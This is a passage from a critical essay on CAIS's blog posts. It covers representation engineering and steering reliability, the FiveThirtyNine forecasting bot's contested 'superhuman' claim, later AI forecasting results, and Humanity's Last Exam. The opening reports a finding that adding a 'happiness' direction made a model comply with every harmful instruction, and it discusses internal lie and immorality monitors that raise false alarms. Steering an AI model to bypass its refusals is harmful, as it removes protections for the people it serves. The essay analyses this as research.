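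The most serious omission is the paper's finding that making a model happier could disable its safeguards. In the post, CAIS mentions happiness as another trait that the method can handle. In the paper, Zou and colleagues gave the 13B model 500 harmful instructions. It normally complied with none of them, but it complied with all of them when the researchers added the happiness direction.

CAIS also left out good news. When Zou and colleagues made another model, Vicuna, more sensitive to harmfulness, it refused 83% of harmful requests under an automated attack, up from 16%. It still followed 92% of harmless requests, down from 98%.

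CAIS wrote in the post that researchers can identify traits "live at the point of output", but Zou and colleagues were more cautious in the paper. Their lie detector also reacted when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and their immorality indicator responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. They acknowledged that the indicator might not reliably track intent. A monitor with these faults could raise many false alarms.

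### Later evidence on reliability

The most favourable evidence since then comes from *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025). They found that representation engineering controlled behaviour better than prompting in about three-quarters of comparisons. But they warn that most of the comparisons came from papers on representation engineering, written by researchers with an interest in the result. They also report that small changes in settings can spoil the effect, that some traits don't respond, and that steering can backfire on particular inputs even when it works on average.

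In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2026) tested 36 sets of two-choice questions on one Llama 2 model to find out why steering is unreliable. Steering worked best when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way and the two groups of activations lay far apart along the chosen direction. Braun concluded that a straight line is too simple a description of some behaviours. Different prompts produced different directions for the same behaviour, which worked about equally well. Finding a direction that makes a model more honest is therefore weak evidence that the model has one internal representation of honesty.

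A developer can partly predict whether steering will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between the centres of the two groups by the scatter within them. In the two-number example above, this is 25 divided by 20.5, or about 1.2. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. The ratio is a useful check, but it leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and the study covered only multiple-choice answers.

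Steering can also succeed and still do damage, as the happiness experiment showed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three open models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

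Some effects are hard to guess. In one model, steering it towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check compares a new direction with the direction for refusing harmful requests, on the assumption that dissimilar directions won't interfere. Ong and colleagues found that this check did not work. In 68–78% of cases, their own method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Developers could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but they would still have to run the tests.

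These experiments used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how well steering works on the largest systems. Still, the results make the post's talk of reading a model's mind seem premature.

### The textbook and course

In May 2024, CAIS announced on the blog *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Hendrycks. It is for a wider audience than the research posts and requires no technical background. Hendrycks first covers catastrophic risks and the basics of machine learning, then safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and governance, including how competition can push companies and countries to take risks that none of them wants.

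CAIS also runs a course of the same name to bring people from other fields into AI safety. Ren and colleagues shared a preview of *Safetywashing* with the course and thanked six people for their feedback. They thought the paper could also serve as an introduction to the field.

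## The forecasting bot and Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024 CAIS launched two projects on the blog within a week. The first was FiveThirtyNine, a free bot that estimated the probability of any event a user asked about. The second was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions.

The bot's name is a play on FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site founded by Nate Silver. Silver had recently guessed that AI would need "15 or 20" years to become superhuman at forecasting. In their launch post, Phan and colleagues replied that their bot had already reached that level.

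### How FiveThirtyNine made a forecast

FiveThirtyNine was a set of instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. CAIS did not train the model any further. A forecast went through these steps:

1. The prompt told GPT-4o to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting, and GPT-4o wrote search queries for relevant news and opinion articles.
2. It summarized the key facts from the articles and from its own training.
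3. It listed reasons for and against the event and weighed each by its strength.
4. It combined the reasons, allowed for the media's preference for bad and sensational news, and gave a tentative probability.
5. It checked whether that figure was plausible, moved it up or down, and gave a final one.

The bot's final estimate was that Donald Trump had a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election. It produced a forecast in seconds, which is an advantage over a crowd of people.

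Good human forecasters also weigh reasons on both sides and correct for slanted news. But they usually start with arithmetic, such as calculating how often similar events have happened or how fast a number has been growing, and none of the five steps required arithmetic.

### A lead of about one question

Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 questions from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts into a crowd forecast. The outcomes were already known, so they tried to restrict the bot to articles from before a set date. They reported accuracy of 87.7% ± 1.4 for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd.

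The bot's lead of 0.7 points on 177 questions is about one question. The crowd's score matches 154 right answers, and the bot's matches slightly over 155, averaged over repeated runs. The reported margin of error, 1.4 points, is already twice the lead. It probably covers only the variation between runs, because the standard-error formula for benchmarks gives about 2.5 points for a test this short. The bot could therefore be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the crowd.

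Accuracy is also a poor measure of forecasting. If a forecast counts as right whenever the outcome it rated likelier happens, then forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit. Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Anyone can get every question right if the questions are all about whether the sun will rise.

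Forecasting researchers prefer the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one person gives an event a 51% chance and another gives it 95%. If it happens, the first scores 0.49² = 0.240 and the second 0.05² = 0.0025. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.260 and the second 0.903, so a confident wrong forecast scores much worse than an uncertain one.

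The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 99% has an expected score of 0.294, though both would have the same accuracy.

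CAIS gave Brier scores in a short technical report, but not in the blog post. The bot scored worse than the crowd until the researchers applied Platt scaling, a statistical correction that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to fit past results. The table also includes a later test by Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, who ran CAIS's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023.

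| Test | Crowd | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS, 177 questions, before correction | 0.0952 | 0.0999 |
| CAIS, 177 questions, after correction | 0.0952 | 0.0934 |
| Halawi, 324 newer questions | 0.141 | 0.195 |

In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. It's a fair question, since the bot won by only 0.0018. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges that a simple bot this good would make much of its work obsolete.

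### From matching the crowd to "superhuman"

The argument for calling FiveThirtyNine superhuman was that it matched a crowd of forecasters, and such crowds are "for the most part superhuman" because combining many forecasts cancels out individual errors. Phan and colleagues compared the bot to image classifiers, which are called superhuman on ImageNet even though specially altered pictures can fool them.

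This is a defensible use of "superhuman". FutureSearch wanted a stricter definition, under which a bot must consistently beat the crowd on many randomly chosen questions from a good platform. A reader objected that this was unfair because the crowd already outperforms nearly everybody in it. FutureSearch answered that a few people do about as well as the crowd, so matching it is not beyond human ability.

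The definition matters less than the evidence, because on either definition the bot has to match the crowd on questions in general, and CAIS had shown this only for 177 old questions. Many readers also never saw the qualifications. According to FutureSearch, a Twitter thread claiming that AI could predict the future "at a superhuman level" had over half a million views within two days.

### What the critics found

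The most serious objection was that the bot may have seen some of the answers. This could have happened in three ways.

First, a search engine's date filter uses the date a page first appeared, but publishers update pages later. One critic searched for an Israeli attack on Iran, the subject of CAIS's own example, with a cut-off of 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained news from April 2024. The bot's makers replied that they had filtered articles more carefully than people assumed. The critic rechecked the code and confirmed that it looked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted that those tags were reliable.

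Second, later events affect which old articles are easy to find. If one country invades another, people will link to the articles that predicted it, and those will rise in search results. A commenter raised this problem on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, CAIS's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Checking article dates can't solve it, because every article may really be old.

Third, GPT-4o had information about events after October 2023, when CAIS believed its training data ended. In *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Alexander reports that this information seemed to include an earthquake in November 2023. Halawi found that it also included who became speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

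Halawi's test on newer questions reduced this third problem, and the bot did much worse. Its score of 0.195 was about halfway between the crowd's and the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The crowd also did worse than on CAIS's questions, so the new ones were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the bot fell so far behind the crowd. One informal test can't show how much of the original result came from leaked answers, but it is better evidence of how the bot would do on unfamiliar questions than the 177 questions are.

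The public demo made the bot's weaknesses easy to see. Alexander asked whether Próspera, a small private city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 people in 2027, and the bot gave a 35% chance. It gave the same chance for 100,000 people in 2028, without working out how many already lived there. It also gave Joe Biden a 55% chance of still being president in October 2025, although he had dropped out of the race. Another user got 35% for Iran having a nuclear weapon before 2030, but only 30% for before 2040.

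Phan and colleagues had admitted some of these problems in the post. They wrote that the bot did badly on recent events and on questions that would resolve very soon, that it tended to assume Biden was still running, and that its probabilities were not always consistent. It also answered questions that made no sense. These limitations explain the Biden and Iran answers fairly well. But a forecaster that ignores a hundredfold difference in population has a reasoning problem, and it's hard to see how it could match a good crowd across many subjects.

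A few strange answers can't refute an average over 177 questions, since people trying to break a bot will choose unusual questions. Metaculus's live tournaments are a better test because bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, so no answers can leak. Metaculus staff invited Hendrycks to enter the bot and offered to pay the running costs. Metaculus described CAIS's methodology as "highly contested" in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*.

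CAIS revised the post's wording but not its accuracy figures. A forum reader had quoted an early version of the paragraph about the test and asked whether all 177 questions were about Israel attacking Iran. The paragraph now introduces the Israel-Iran question with "for example" and mentions the full set of events. CAIS introduces FiveThirtyNine on the forum as "an AI forecasting bot", but on the blog still calls it "a superhuman AI forecasting bot". The blog post has no correction note and does not mention Halawi's result.

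### AI forecasting in 2026

Better evidence on the 2024 claim comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark to which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute keeps adding questions about the future. In its first results, published in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), GPT-4o forecast about as well as the median member of the public, even when it could use news articles. CAIS had built its bot on the same model.

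Newer models improved quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best ones appeared to beat the crowd but remained well behind a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best Brier score improved from 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 to 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were 0.017 points ahead. The institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

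It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves current information and combines forecasts from several models. It is a more elaborate version of FiveThirtyNine, with much better models.

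"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a test with wide margins of error can miss a real difference. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and make updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about teamwork is reasonable.

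Some systems may also be relying on other people's forecasts. Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, found 442 demonstrably worse and none demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's simple test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

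The forecasts can still be useful, since the superforecasters saw the prices too. But many questions policymakers care about have no market, and a system that needs one will be least helpful for those.

Metaculus's live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Its staff compare a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores since the series began. A negative score means the professionals won, and zero would mean a tie.

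| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead had almost disappeared by summer 2026, although four of the ten still finished above every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with a company that had a bot in the Cup, warns that the Cup's results are "more like exhibition results" than a strict comparison.

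By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI at least as good as top humans at forecasting traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions, such as how a particular winner would affect the economy, seemed harder for it. AI is also weak at forecasting progress in AI. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters wrongly saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year.

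CAIS was therefore right about the direction and much closer than Silver on the timing. AI drew roughly level with the best forecasters about two years after the launch of FiveThirtyNine, not 15 or 20. But the later results don't vindicate CAIS's claim about FiveThirtyNine. In the season when CAIS announced it, professionals clearly beat a team of the best bots in the Metaculus tournament, and GPT-4o was forecasting about as well as an ordinary member of the public. CAIS could have correctly predicted that bots would soon be this good without saying that it had already built one.

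### Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS's other launch, Humanity's Last Exam, was closer to its earlier work. By September 2024 the leading models scored close to the maximum on MMLU, Hendrycks's general-knowledge test, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, asked experts in every field for questions that would still be too hard for the models.

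The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers banned questions about weapons.

Each question had to have a short answer that a computer could check, and several leading models had to fail to answer it correctly before a human looked at it. People made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this first stage, and expert reviewers then narrowed them down. Long Phan, who had also worked on FiveThirtyNine, and nearly 1,000 co-authors released the dataset in January 2025 with the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*. The final version has 2,500 questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics.

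GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right, and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, got about 9%. The scores were low partly because the organisers had deliberately removed questions that such models could answer. They are a useful baseline for measuring progress, but they don't mean that the models knew only 3% or 9% of what experts know.

Scores then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, both without web search or other tools.

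The exam meets most of the criteria in *Devising ML Metrics*. It has enough questions to detect fairly small improvements, one headline score and many authors, and it doesn't need people to grade the answers. It does less well on the advice to include a human score, since no person could sit the whole exam. A specialist might answer the questions in one narrow field but few others.

It is also unclear how high a model could score on the exam, because some of the official answers are wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. It partly blamed the review process, which didn't require reviewers to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The selection method makes this worse. If a question's official answer is wrong,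 every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question easily passes the first stage.

The organisers' later review found fewer errors, about 18% in those subjects and 15% across the exam. If 15% is right, somebody who knew every correct answer would score about 85%. A model that scored much higher would probably have memorized the official answers, including the wrong ones. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between 9% and 57%, so the essay's warning that one serious fault can ruin a benchmark doesn't quite apply. The errors matter much more once the best models are a few points apart near the top.

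Humanity's Last Exam measures capability, and CAIS presented it that way, so it isn't an example of the safetywashing that CAIS researchers had criticized two months earlier. A high score shows that a model can answer difficult academic questions that have definite answers. Phan and co-authors wrote that it would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. A high score is even weaker evidence that a model is honest, refuses dangerous requests or behaves well when nobody is checking. It could be a reason for more caution, since the same knowledge makes a model more useful to people who want to do harm.

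The paper's second measure, calibration, is more relevant to safety. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers, and the early models often gave high ratings to wrong answers. Their calibration errors were mostly above 70 percentage points. A model that gets 9% of the questions right can still be useful if it gives its guesses low confidence ratings, but these models rarely did.
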